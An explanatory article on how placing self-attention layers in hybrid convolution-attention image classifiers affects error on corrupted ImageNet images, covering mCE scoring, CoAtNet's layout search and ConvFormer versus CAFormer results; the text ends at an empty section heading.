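# Corruption robustness of hybrid convolution-attention networks and where to place the attention layers

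## What are hybrid networks, and how is corruption error measured?

A hybrid network is an image classifier that uses both convolution and self-attention to pass information between positions in an image. Convolution combines each position with its near neighbours, using weights that are fixed after training. Self-attention combines each position with all the others, using weights that the network computes for each image. Convolutional networks dominated computer vision through the 2010s. In 2020, the Vision Transformer (ViT) replaced nearly all of the convolution with self-attention, a technique from language processing, and hybrid designs soon followed.

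Corruption robustness is a classifier's ability to give the right label when noise, blur, bad weather or file compression has degraded the image. Several groups reported in 2021 that vision transformers do better on such images than convolutional networks. *Understanding The Robustness in Vision Transformers* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2022) attributes part of the advantage to self-attention, but also notes that ConvNeXt, a purely convolutional network, had begun to match transformers. A hybrid network uses attention in only some of its layers, so its error on corrupted images may depend on where those layers are.

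### Convolution and self-attention

Inside a network an image is a grid of positions, and each position holds a vector of numbers, its token. Convolution computes the new token at position *i* as a weighted sum over a small neighbourhood *N*:

$$y_i = \sum_{\delta \in N} W_\delta \, x_{i+\delta}$$

For a 3×3 convolution, *N* contains nine offsets, one for the position itself and eight for the positions around it. Training sets the weights $W_\delta$, which depend only on the offset. In a full convolution, each $W_\delta$ is a matrix that also mixes the components of the vector, known as channels. A depthwise convolution uses one number per channel for each offset, so the channels stay separate. It takes less computation and is common in recent designs.

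Self-attention first multiplies each token by three learned matrices to get a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The new token is a weighted average of all the values, and the weights depend on how well the query at *i* matches each key:

$$y_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here *d* is the dimension of the query and key vectors. The weights $a_{ij}$ are positive and add up to one. Most networks run several of these operations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values.

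A small example shows how convolution and attention differ. Three neighbouring tokens are single numbers, and each operator computes a new middle token. The convolution has weights ¼, ½ and ¼, and for attention, the query, key and value of each token equal the token itself. If all three tokens are 1, both operators return 1. A corruption then shifts the third token by 2, either down to −1 or up to 3.

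| Tokens | Convolution, middle output | Attention weights | Attention, middle output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 1, 1, −1 | 0.50 | 0.47, 0.47, 0.06 | 0.87 |
| 1, 1, 3 | 1.50 | 0.11, 0.11, 0.79 | 2.57 |

The convolution passes on a quarter of the disturbance whether the shift is upward or downward. Attention nearly removes the downward shift, because the key −1 matches the query 1 badly, and magnifies the upward shift, because the key 3 matches it very well. In a real network, what counts as a match depends on the learned matrices, so we can't tell from the formulas alone which operator is more robust and have to run experiments.

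The attention formula also has no term for the distance between tokens, so shuffling the tokens only shuffles the outputs in the same way. Transformers therefore add position information separately. In *Towards Robust Vision Transformer*, Mao, Qi and colleagues (2021) removed the position information from DeiT-Ti, a small plain transformer, and its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images fell from 72.2% to 68.3%. A convolution doesn't need added position information because each of its weights belongs to a particular offset.

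### Tokens, blocks, stages and layouts

The first layers, called the stem, turn pixels into tokens. The original ViT cuts a 224×224-pixel image into 16×16-pixel patches and maps each to one token, which gives a 14×14 grid. Many later networks start with a finer 56×56 grid, where each token covers 4×4 pixels.

A series of blocks follows the stem. A typical block has a token mixer, either convolution or attention, followed by a small network that processes each token separately. The block adds the output of each part to that part's input, so information can also pass through unchanged. Some designs also use channel attention, which computes weights between channels instead of positions. Here, "attention" alone means attention over positions.

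Blocks that work at the same resolution form a stage. A typical hierarchical network has four stages and merges neighbouring tokens between them, which halves the height and width of the feature map.

| Stage | Grid for a 224-pixel image | Tokens | Pixels per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56×56 | 3,136 | 4×4 |
| 2 | 28×28 | 784 | 8×8 |
| 3 | 14×14 | 196 | 16×16 |
| 4 | 7×7 | 49 | 32×32 |

Full attention would compare about 9.8 million pairs of tokens over the first grid and 2,401 over the last, so the amount of computation alone gives designers a reason to place attention late. Swin, a hierarchical transformer often used as a baseline, avoids most of this computation by restricting attention to small windows.

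Mao and colleagues describe a network by its number of blocks in each stage. In their notation DeiT-Ti is [0, 0, 12, 0], because all twelve of its blocks work on the 14×14 grid. A plain transformer like this has no high-resolution stages, and its first attention block already works at a resolution that a hierarchical network reaches only in stage 3. "Early" can therefore refer to depth or to resolution, and a block that is early in one sense may not be early in the other.

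The table shows the main ways to arrange the operators, where C is a convolution block and A is an attention block. It uses two blocks per stage for illustration, but the number varies in real networks.

| Layout | Order from input to output | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Late attention | CC – CC – AA – AA | CoAtNet, CAFormer, FAN-Hybrid |
| Early attention | AA – AA – CC – CC | Mostly variants built for experiments |
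| Alternation | CA – CA – CA – CA | AlterNet |
| Convolution inside the transformer block | Both operators in the same block | ConViT, CvT, RVT |

FAN-Hybrid, from Zhou and colleagues, has ConvNeXt blocks in its first two stages and attention blocks after them. RVT, from Mao and colleagues, keeps attention for mixing tokens but adds a convolution to the small network that follows it, so tokens exchange information there too. CvT uses convolution to compute the queries, keys and values. ConViT's attention layers start training with convolution-like weights but can learn different ones.

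### ImageNet-C and CIFAR-100-C

ImageNet, the standard benchmark for image classification, has 1,000 classes, about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C by applying 15 corruptions to the validation images at five severities each. That makes 75 corrupted copies of the validation set, or 3.75 million images. The corruptions are:

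- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom blur
- weather: snow, frost, fog and changed brightness
- digital: changed contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

The mildest versions are hard to notice and the harshest nearly destroy the image. Where possible, the corruption varies from image to image. For example, no two photographs get the same fog.

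ImageNet-C tests a network on corruptions it has not trained on. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers to keep its 15 corruptions out of training, and they supply four more (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) for tuning. They permit other augmentation, which leaves some cases unclear. Mao and colleagues warn that RandAugment, a routine part of transformer training, conflicts with ImageNet-C and may make comparisons unfair.

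Corruption robustness measures a classifier's average performance on images damaged in ways that don't depend on the classifier. Adversarial robustness measures its performance under the worst small change that an attacker can find for that particular network. A network can do well on one and poorly on the other, so it matters which one a paper reports. In the component tests of Mao and colleagues, "robust accuracy" means accuracy under an adversarial attack, and their ImageNet-C results are reported separately.

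CIFAR-100-C applies the same kind of damage to the CIFAR-100 test set, which has 10,000 images of 32×32 pixels in 100 classes. Experiments on it need much less compute, so it suits studies that train many network variants. The 2019 paper announced a version for the ten-class CIFAR-10, and the 100-class version is made the same way. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions*, count 19 corruption types in the CIFAR sets, including the four extra ones. Some papers average over 15 of them and others over all 19, usually without dividing by a baseline, so a CIFAR-100-C error is not on the same scale as an ImageNet-C score. The network stages also differ, since a network for 32-pixel images often begins on a 32×32 grid and ends at 4×4, where a "late" layer handles far fewer tokens than one at 14×14.

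Both benchmarks use software to corrupt images. Wang and colleagues point out that these corruptions do not cover all the variation in real images, and list newer test sets such as ImageNet-3DCC, which uses scene geometry to make fog and blur more realistic. The experiments on attention placement mostly use the older sets.

### Mean corruption error

Some corruptions are harder than others. To put them on a common scale, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's errors by those of AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012. Let $E_{s,c}$ be the share of images that the network misclassifies under corruption *c* at severity *s*. The corruption error for *c*, and the mean corruption error (mCE) over all 15 corruptions, are

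$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}, \qquad \mathrm{mCE} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15} \mathrm{CE}_c$$

Papers multiply the result by 100. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

Take Gaussian noise. AlexNet's average error over the five severities is 88.6%. The *Appendix to Increasing the robustness of DNNs against image corruptions* gives ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, an average accuracy of 29.3% on the same corruption, hence an error of 70.7%. Both averages run over five severities, so the ratio of averages equals the ratio of sums:

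$$\mathrm{CE}_{\text{Gaussian noise}} = \frac{5 \times 70.7}{5 \times 88.6} = 0.798$$

Multiplied by 100, that is 79.8, which the benchmark paper lists as 80. Repeating the calculation for the other 14 corruptions and averaging all 15 results gives ResNet-50's published mCE of 76.7.

Dividing by AlexNet's error also changes how much each corruption counts. AlexNet misclassifies 56.5% of images with altered brightness and 92.3% of those with impulse noise, so one extra percentage point of error adds 1.8 points to the brightness score but 1.1 to the impulse-noise score. A network's advantage on noise therefore counts somewhat less in mCE than in a plain average.

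### Scores that resemble mCE

Mean accuracy is the share of correct answers averaged over all corruptions and severities, without a baseline. The *Appendix to Increasing the robustness of DNNs against image corruptions* reports 39.2% for ResNet-50 and 21.1% for AlexNet. Dividing ResNet-50's mean error of 60.8% by AlexNet's 78.9% gives 77.1%, slightly above ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7% because mCE averages 15 separate ratios. The breakdown by corruption in Zhou and colleagues has 16 columns, which leave out zoom blur and elastic distortion and include three of the extra corruptions, so their mean accuracies may not be comparable with means over the standard 15.

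Neither score separates robustness from overall accuracy, because a network that classifies clean images better will usually classify corrupted ones better too. Hendrycks and Dietterich addressed this with a relative mCE, which subtracts the clean error from each corrupted error before dividing by the same difference for AlexNet. ResNet-50's relative mCE is 105.0, slightly worse than AlexNet's 100, although its ordinary mCE is far better. They concluded that most of the progress between the two networks came from higher overall accuracy.

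Zhou and colleagues use retention, which is accuracy on corrupted images divided by clean accuracy, for a similar purpose. The choice of score can reverse a ranking. In their results, ConvNeXt-T classifies 59.1% of corrupted images correctly and DeiT-S, a plain transformer, 58.1%. But DeiT-S has the higher retention, 72.7% against 72.0%, because its clean accuracy is lower, 79.9% against 82.1%. They call DeiT-S more robust, which is true by retention but not by accuracy on corrupted images. Someone choosing a network for foggy photographs would presumably want the higher accuracy. Retention is more useful for studying what an operator does beyond raising accuracy in general, though it too can overrate a network with low clean accuracy.

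Using a different baseline also changes the scale. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) divides by the errors of ResNet-50 and reports 77.86 for Swin-T, the smallest standard Swin, and 67.55 for ConvNeXt-T. (The headings of the last two columns in its table are swapped, so these values appear under the label for average accuracy.) These scores look much worse than AlexNet-based scores in the 50s mostly because the baseline is different. Dividing Swin-T's AlexNet-based score of 59.6 by ResNet-50's 0.767 gives 77.7, almost the same as the reported figure. The change of baseline also widens the gaps between networks by about 30%.

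### How far published values differ

Two papers can report different mCE values for the same named network, even when both use AlexNet as the baseline. The table below compares the values from Mao and colleagues with those from Zhou and colleagues. The asterisk in RVT-S* and RVT-B* marks versions of the basic RVT with a modified attention formula and an extra form of data augmentation.

| Network | Mao and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues | Difference |
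|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | 62.0 | 59.6 | −2.4 |
| RVT-S* | 49.4 | 51.4 | +2.0 |
| Swin-B | 54.4 | 54.4 | 0 |
| RVT-B* | 46.8 | 46.8 | 0 |

Between the two papers, the corruption error rises for one of the small networks and falls for the other, so adding a constant to one paper's figures would not reconcile them. RVT-S*'s error is 12.6 points lower than Swin-T's in one paper and 8.2 points lower in the other. Both papers list the same clean accuracy for each network, 81.2% for Swin-T and 81.9% for RVT-S*, which suggests that the disagreement arose in testing on the corrupted images or in copying the results. The exact matches for the larger networks may only mean that the later paper took those figures from the earlier one. Figures can also differ within a single paper. Zhou and colleagues give ConvNeXt-T an mCE of 54.8 in one table and 53.2 in another.

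Small differences in procedure are one likely cause. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that researchers have used slightly different pipelines for ImageNet-C. For example, the official images are lightly compressed JPEG files, so a noisy image also has some compression damage. A group that generates its own corruptions and doesn't save them as JPEGs before testing uses slightly different images. The AlexNet errors in the denominator could vary too, though *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) lists them to six decimal places (0.886428 for Gaussian noise), and they match the original values after rounding.

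Networks with the same name can also have different weights. Wang and colleagues measured an mCE of 67.98 for a ResNet-50 with 80.09% clean accuracy, almost nine points below the original 76.7, which shows how much a newer training recipe can lower the error of an unchanged architecture. They complain that many papers don't report standard scores such as mCE.

Moving attention from one stage to another may change mCE by only a point or two. That is no larger than the disagreement over Swin-T or RVT-S*, so comparing numbers from different papers can create, hide or reverse an effect of this size. A comparison within one paper, and preferably within one table, keeps the image files, preprocessing and denominators the same. If the two networks also share their size and training recipe, they form a matched pair, and the difference between them is evidence about the layout. If each network was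 trained only once, however, some or all of that difference may come from variation between training runs.

DeiT-S shows how easy the mistake is to make. Mao and colleagues report an mCE of 54.6 for it, 0.2 points better than the 54.8 that Zhou and colleagues report for ConvNeXt-T. But Zhou and colleagues also tested a ViT-S with the DeiT training recipe and the same clean accuracy as DeiT-S. Its mCE was 56.2, 1.4 points worse than ConvNeXt-T's in the same table.

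## Why do designs such as CoAtNet put convolution first and attention last?

Most hybrid designs put convolution first because attention takes a lot of computation on a fine grid, and because networks with early convolution trained more easily and classified clean images better. Designers worked out these reasons in 2021, and none of them concerned corrupted images. *CoAtNet* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2021) made the most systematic comparison. It first combined convolution and attention in a single operation, then tested five ways of arranging the two operators across a network.

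### Relative attention

Depthwise convolution weights tokens by their offset, and attention weights them by their content. CoAtNet's relative attention adds a term of each kind inside the softmax, the step that turns scores into positive weights adding up to one. Without the query, key and value matrices, the formula is

$$y_i = \sum_j \frac{\exp(x_i \cdot x_j + w_{i-j})}{\sum_k \exp(x_i \cdot x_k + w_{i-k})} \, x_j$$

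The content term $x_i \cdot x_j$ measures how well two tokens match. The position term $w_{i-j}$ is a learned number shared by all pairs of tokens with the same offset, as in a convolution kernel. A 3×3 depthwise convolution learns nine such numbers per channel, while relative attention learns one per head for every possible offset. On a 14×14 grid, offsets run from −13 to 13 along each axis, so each head has 27 × 27 = 729 of these numbers.

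If all the position terms are zero, the formula reduces to ordinary attention. If all the content terms are equal, the weights depend only on the offset, and the operation is in effect a depthwise convolution whose kernel covers the whole grid. But softmax weights are always positive, so a single head can blur its input but can't subtract one neighbour from another, which is how a convolution detects edges.

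The position term also affects how attention responds to a disturbance. In the earlier example with tokens 1, 1 and 3, plain attention gave a middle output of 2.57 instead of the undisturbed 1. A position term of 2 for the middle token and 0 for its neighbours lowers that output to 1.94, because the middle token now gets as much weight as the corrupted one. But a network could also learn position terms that give distant tokens more weight, so the formula does not guarantee robustness to corruption.

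Dai and colleagues measured how much relative attention adds to clean accuracy. On ImageNet-1K, their network reached 84.1% with relative attention and 83.8% without it. They also pre-trained both versions on ImageNet-21K, a set of 12.7 million images, and fine-tuned them on ImageNet-1K. The two were almost equal after pre-training (53.0% and 52.8%), but after fine-tuning the version with relative attention reached 87.9% and the other 87.4%. The researchers concluded that relative attention mainly helps a network generalise and does little for its capacity to fit a large dataset.

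### The cost of attention on a fine grid

Relative attention still compares every token with every other. That makes about 9.8 million pairs on a 56×56 grid and 38,416 on a 14×14 grid. The finer grid has 16 times as many tokens and therefore 256 times as many pairs. A 3×3 convolution uses only 9 pairs per token, or 28,224 on the 56×56 grid, so its computation grows in proportion to the number of tokens.

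The difference in computation is somewhat smaller than the difference in the number of pairs, because networks use fewer channels at high resolution. Each pair takes about two multiply-adds per channel, one for the matching score and one for the weighted average. The table uses this figure to estimate the computation in CoAtNet-0, the smallest version, as if every stage used attention. Its stages are S0 to S4, where S0 is a stem of two convolution layers on a 112×112 grid.

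| Stage | Grid | Blocks in CoAtNet-0 | Channels | Token pairs | Multiply-adds on pairs, per attention block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 56×56 | 2 convolution | 96 | 9,834,496 | 1,888 million |
| S2 | 28×28 | 3 convolution | 192 | 614,656 | 236 million |
| S3 | 14×14 | 5 attention | 384 | 38,416 | 30 million |
| S4 | 7×7 | 2 attention | 768 | 2,401 | 4 million |

Once channels are counted, attention over token pairs takes 64 times as much compute in S1 as in S3, rather than 256 times. A single attention block in S1 would still need about 1.9 billion multiply-adds for its token pairs, while all of CoAtNet-0 needs 4.2 billion. Each head would also compute 9.8 million attention weights per image. In S2, attention takes a lot of compute but is feasible, so compute alone doesn't determine which operator belongs there.

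Some forms of attention need less computation than full attention. Swin computes attention within small windows, and linear attention replaces the softmax with an operation whose computation grows in proportion to the number of tokens. Dai and colleagues rejected windows partly because rearranging data in memory was very slow on TPUs, Google's AI chips, so part of the case for late attention depends on the hardware of 2021. They tried linear attention only briefly and didn't get good results.

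### The layout search

Dai and colleagues fixed S1 as convolution because attention there would take too much computation, and varied the other three stages. Their four staged layouts were C-C-C-C, C-C-C-A, C-C-A-A and C-A-A-A, where the letters describe S1 to S4 in order, with C for convolution and A for attention. The fifth candidate was a transformer with no convolution stages, which used relative attention and ViT's 16×16-pixel patches. All five had similar numbers of parameters and needed similar amounts of computation.

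The convolution stages use MBConv blocks, which expand each token to four times as many channels, apply a 3×3 depthwise convolution, and then reduce the number of channels again. The blocks also contain a form of channel attention.

The researchers trained each candidate without augmentation or regularisation, for 300 epochs (passes through the data) on ImageNet-1K and three on JFT, an internal Google dataset of more than 300 million loosely labelled images. They used ImageNet-1K to compare generalisation, meaning how accurate a network is on new images for a given training loss. They used JFT, which is too large to memorise in three epochs, to compare capacity, meaning how well a network fits its training data.

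| Layout | Generalisation on ImageNet-1K | Capacity on JFT |
|---|---|---|
| C-C-C-C | Joint first | Fifth |
| C-C-C-A | Joint first | Fourth |
| C-C-A-A | Third, level or slightly behind | Joint first |
| C-A-A-A | Fourth | Joint first |
| Plain transformer | Fifth, by a wide margin | Third |

Layouts with more convolution tended to generalise better, though C-C-C-C and C-C-C-A generalised about equally well. More attention raised capacity only up to a point, since C-A-A-A did no better on JFT than C-C-A-A, and the plain transformer did worse than both. Dai and colleagues inferred that convolution handles low-level detail as well as attention does, with much less computation. They suspected that the plain transformer lost information when its stem reduced each patch to one token.

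A transfer test decided between the two layouts that led on JFT. The researchers fine-tuned both JFT-trained networks on ImageNet-1K for 30 epochs.

| Measure | C-C-A-A | C-A-A-A |
|---|---|---|
| Precision on JFT | 34.40% | 34.36% |
| ImageNet accuracy at 224 pixels | 82.39% | 81.78% |
| ImageNet accuracy at 384 pixels | 84.23% | 84.02% |

C-C-A-A scored 0.61 points higher than the alternative at the lower resolution and 0.21 higher at the higher resolution, and it needed less compute, so it became CoAtNet's layout. These margins are narrow, and the paper reports one result per network, with no measure of variation across repeated runs.

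A further experiment varied the number of blocks while keeping the C-C-A-A order. CoAtNet-2 has six convolution blocks in S2 and 14 attention blocks in S3, and reaches 84.1% on ImageNet-1K. Accuracy fell to 83.4% with two convolution blocks and 18 attention blocks, and to 84.0% with eight and 12. Replacing four convolution blocks with attention therefore lowered accuracy by more than the difference between C-C-A-A and C-A-A-A at either resolution. In the largest versions, CoAtNet-6 and CoAtNet-7, two thirds of S2's convolution blocks were moved into S3 to save memory, so S3 has eight convolution blocks and 42 attention blocks.

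Dai and colleagues required every convolution stage to precede every attention stage, so their search can't show that convolution must come first. They based the rule on a prior belief that local patterns are more common in early stages and that convolution processes them better. No candidate put attention before convolution or alternated the two. AlterNet later alternated them as a direct challenge to the rule.

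### Reasons from other designs

Three other papers from 2021 use a similar order for different reasons. Srinivas, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Bottleneck Transformers for Visual Recognition*, chose it to limit computation. Their network, BoTNet, is a ResNet in which attention replaces the last three 3×3 convolutions. They designed it mainly to find and outline objects in 1024×1024-pixel images. At that size, attention would have to compare 4.3 billion pairs of tokens on the 256×256 grid of the first stage, but only about a million on the 32×32 grid of the last.

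BoTNet's results also suggest that the coarsest grid is not the best place for attention when computation is less of a concern. On 224-pixel ImageNet images, the last stage of a ResNet has only 7×7 positions, and putting attention there raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.8% to just 77.0%. Using attention in the last stage but keeping its grid at 14×14 raised accuracy to 77.7%, with about 11% more computation than the original ResNet-50. With longer training and stronger augmentation, the gains over ResNet-50 were 0.6 points at 7×7 and 1.4 points at 14×14.

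Graham, El-Nouby and colleagues (2021) wanted a fast classifier. In a preliminary experiment for *LeViT*, they placed the first stages of a ResNet-50 before a DeiT-S and removed some of its transformer layers to keep the running time similar.

| ResNet-50 stages | DeiT-S layers | Parameters | Images per second | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 22.0 million | 966 | 79.9% |
| 1 | 9 | 17.1 million | 995 | 80.6% |
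| 2 | 6 | 13.1 million | 1,048 | 80.9% |
| 3 | 3 | 15.1 million | 1,054 | 80.1% |
| 4 | 0 | 25.5 million | 1,254 | 78.4% |

The best network was also the smallest. It had two convolution stages followed by attention on a 14×14 grid, the same division as CoAtNet's. The combined networks learned about as fast as a convolutional network in the early epochs and then at the pace of DeiT-S. Graham and colleagues suggest that convolution learns low-level features efficiently, so the transformer soon has useful tokens. They also found that the first layer of a trained DeiT had learned filters much like those of a convolutional network, so a transformer apparently spends part of its training learning something that convolution has built in.

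The final LeViT uses much less convolution than the best network in this experiment. Four 3×3 convolutions reduce the image to 14×14 tokens, and attention does nearly all the mixing after that. Its attention has a learned position term like CoAtNet's, but the term depends only on the size of the offset, so a neighbour on the left gets the same term as one on the right.

In *Early Convolutions Help Transformers See Better*, Xiao, Singh and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of changing only the stem. They replaced the 16×16 patches of a ViT with a short stack of 3×3 convolutions and removed one transformer block to keep the computation about equal. At the size of a ViT-S, ImageNet error after 400 epochs fell from 19.6% to 18.6%. The two networks are otherwise the same, so this is close to a controlled comparison, although the change affects only the first few layers.

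The convolutional stem also made training less sensitive to the choice of optimiser and learning rate. The original ViT needed AdamW, an optimiser that adapts its step size for each weight, and lost up to ten points of accuracy with the simpler SGD. With the convolutional stem, the gap shrank to less than 0.2 points in long training runs, and the network trained well across a wider range of learning rates. Xiao and colleagues therefore call the convolutional stem "more robust". They mean robustness to training settings, which is unrelated to robustness to corrupted images.

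Their result weakens one conclusion from the CoAtNet search. The plain transformer in that search had no convolution stages, but it also had a different stem from the other candidates, and a patch stem alone lowers a transformer's accuracy by a point or more. A transformer with a convolutional stem might have done considerably better, but Dai and colleagues didn't include one.

Xiao and colleagues also argue that a little convolution is enough. They point out that the original ViT paper tested a hybrid with 40 convolution layers, most of a ResNet-50, and found no improvement over the plain version. That fits the LeViT experiment, where three ResNet stages, also 40 layers, gained only 0.2 points over DeiT-S. CoAtNet, however, has more convolution than just a stem, and its larger versions have more still. CAFormer, from *MetaFormer Baselines for Vision* (2022), also puts two convolution stages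 before two attention stages.

### CoAtNet on corrupted images

"Generalisation" in the CoAtNet search means accuracy on new clean images from the same source as the training data. A network can do well on those and still fail on noisy or foggy ones, and Dai and colleagues report no ImageNet-C result. Independent ImageNet-C scores for CoAtNet are hard to find, and there seems to be no comparison with a convolutional network or a transformer on equal terms.

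CoAtNet's clean accuracy doesn't predict its missing mCE well. CoAtNet-0 reaches 81.6% when trained on ImageNet-1K at 224 pixels. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022), which introduced ConvNeXt, reports mCEs of 62.0 for Swin-T and 53.2 for ConvNeXt-T, which are similar in size to CoAtNet-0 and were trained on the same data at the same resolution. CoAtNet-0's clean accuracy lies between theirs, but their mCEs are almost nine points apart. The training recipe adds uncertainty too, because the published CoAtNets trained on ImageNet-1K use RandAugment, which Mao and colleagues consider unfair in ImageNet-C comparisons.

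*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) provides the closest independent evidence. It benchmarks 40 pre-trained networks, each fine-tuned on six small datasets at 224 pixels using adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered to fool it. The tests covered clean images, three kinds of adversarial attack and a mixture of 11 common corruptions. With two training methods for each network, the ranking has 80 entries.

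| Network | Pre-training data | Overall rank | Mean accuracy over all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet-22K | 1 | 66.0% |
| CoAtNet-2 | ImageNet-12K, then ImageNet-1K | 2 | 62.5% |
| CoAtNet-2 | ImageNet-12K | 3 | 62.9% |

The mean accuracies are the published totals divided by 30, because each total covers six datasets and five kinds of test. The ranking depends on how consistently a network places across the tests, so the second-placed network can have a lower mean than the third. Corruptions make up a fifth of the score and attacks three fifths, so a high rank mostly reflects adversarial robustness. The first-placed network was also pre-trained on different data from the CoAtNets.

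The pre-training data match better among medium-sized networks, where ConvNeXt-T and CoAtNet-0 were both pre-trained on ImageNet-1K. ConvNeXt-T ranked 15th. CoAtNet-0 was not among the top three of its size class and so ranked below 20th. That counts slightly against the hybrid, but the two networks had different training recipes. This CoAtNet-0 was also a variant of Google's original. According to Hugging Face's *Model card for coatnet_0_rw_224.sw_in1k*, Ross Wightman trained this version specifically for timm, a widely used library of image models.

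A more recent paper, *CoCAViT* (2025), does connect early convolution with robustness. It attributes the robustness of its new hybrid partly to "stable low-level features" from the convolutional stages. The version with 28 million parameters classifies 39.8% of ImageNet-A correctly, compared with 24.2% for ConvNeXt-T and 21.1% for Swin-T. ImageNet-A consists of unaltered photographs that are hard to classify, so it doesn't measure robustness to noise or blur. CoCAViT also differs from the other two networks in its attention mechanism, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of its convolutional stages.

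## How much does attention in the late stages lower corruption error?

In the closest available comparison, replacing convolution with attention in the last two stages lowers mCE by 2.4 to 4.3 points. Roughly half of that reduction is associated with higher clean accuracy. *MetaFormer Baselines for Vision* reports results for both designs, ConvFormer, which uses convolution in every stage, and CAFormer, which uses attention in the last two.

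### ConvFormer and CAFormer

ConvFormer and CAFormer networks both have four stages. ConvFormer mixes tokens by convolution in every stage, and CAFormer replaces it with ordinary self-attention only in stages 3 and 4. Both families come in four sizes, S18, S36, M36 and B36, where the number is the total number of blocks. S18 has 3, 3, 9 and 3 blocks in its stages, and the others have 3, 12, 18 and 3, with more channels in M36 and B36. CAFormer therefore uses attention in 12 of the 18 blocks in S18 and 21 of the 36 blocks in the larger networks.

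The two families match closely in size because their token mixers have similar numbers of weights. ConvFormer's mixer doubles the number of channels with a linear map, applies a nonlinear function, mixes neighbouring positions with a 7×7 depthwise convolution, and restores the original number of channels with a second linear map. With *C* channels, each linear map has 2*C*² weights and the depthwise convolution has 49 × 2*C* = 98*C*, for a total of 4*C*² + 98*C*. Attention has 4*C*² weights, in four *C* × *C* matrices for the queries, keys, values and output. With 320 channels, as in stage 3 of S18, that makes 440,960 weights for convolution and 409,600 for attention.

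The table gives the results for networks trained on ImageNet-1K and tested at 224 pixels. In each cell, ConvFormer comes first and CAFormer second.

| Size | Parameters (millions) | Multiply-adds (billions) | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE | Reduction in mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S18 | 27 / 26 | 3.9 / 4.1 | 83.0 / 83.6 | 51.7 / 47.4 | 4.3 |
| S36 | 40 / 39 | 7.6 / 8.0 | 84.1 / 84.5 | 47.1 / 44.7 | 2.4 |
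| M36 | 57 / 56 | 12.8 / 13.2 | 84.5 / 85.2 | 46.5 / 42.6 | 3.9 |
| B36 | 100 / 99 | 22.6 / 23.2 | 84.8 / 85.5 | 46.3 / 42.6 | 3.7 |

The average reduction is 3.6 points. mCE is scaled by AlexNet's error rate, which is 78.9% on corrupted images, so 4.3 points of mCE correspond to about 3.4 percentage points of error. On clean images, the same change improves S18's accuracy by only 0.6 points. CAFormer processes 5% to 6% fewer images per second on an A100 GPU.

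The paper reports only each network's mCE, not its scores on individual corruptions, so we can't tell whether late attention helps mainly with noise, blur, weather or digital damage. Its results on other test sets suggest that the benefit depends on the kind of image. CAFormer's accuracy is 7.7 to 8.4 points higher than ConvFormer's on ImageNet-A, a set of hard but unaltered photographs. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys and other renditions of objects, it is 0 to 2.8 points higher.

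### More training data and higher resolution

The researchers also pre-trained both families on ImageNet-21K and fine-tuned networks for 384-pixel images. CAFormer has the lower mCE in all 16 comparisons. The next table gives the differences in points.

| Training data | Test resolution | S18 | S36 | M36 | B36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 224 | 4.3 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| ImageNet-1K | 384 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
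| ImageNet-21K, then 1K | 224 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| ImageNet-21K, then 1K | 384 | 3.9 | 4.5 | 5.1 | 5.0 |

Pre-training narrows the average gap between the two families at 224 pixels from 3.6 to 2.9 points. It also lowers the error of both families, and in the larger networks it reduces error far more than late attention does. ConvFormer-B36 has an mCE of 35.0 with pre-training, while CAFormer-B36 has 42.6 without it. At the smallest size, pre-training and late attention help about equally. Pre-training lowers the mCE of ConvFormer-S18 to 47.5, and switching to late attention without pre-training lowers it to 47.4.

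*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) found a similar benefit from training data across 326 image classifiers. Among both convolutional networks and transformers, models trained on ImageNet-21K were more robust to corruption than comparable models trained on ImageNet-1K. The study measured robustness by retention, so the benefit is more than a proportional rise in accuracy on clean and corrupted images alike.

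Higher resolution widens the mCE gap between ConvFormer and CAFormer, partly because ConvFormer's mCE rises. When ConvFormer-M36 trained on ImageNet-1K moves to 384 pixels, it gains 1.1 points of clean accuracy, but its mCE rises from 46.5 to 48.4. CAFormer-M36 gains 1.0 points of clean accuracy, and its mCE falls from 42.6 to 41.7. Two older networks in the same table show a similar split. The mCE of ConvNeXt-B, which is purely convolutional, rises from 46.8 to 48.6, while that of Swin-B, which uses attention throughout, falls from 54.4 to 49.4.

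One possible reason is that the convolution kernel covers a smaller share of the image at higher resolution. At 224 pixels, stage 3 works on a 14×14 grid, and a 7×7 kernel spans half its width. At 384 pixels, the grid is 24×24 and the same kernel spans 29% of its width, while CAFormer's attention still covers the whole grid. The paper doesn't test this explanation. Fine-tuning for 384 pixels also drops Mixup and CutMix, two augmentations that combine training images, and ConvFormer may depend on them more than CAFormer does.

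### Networks with equal clean accuracy

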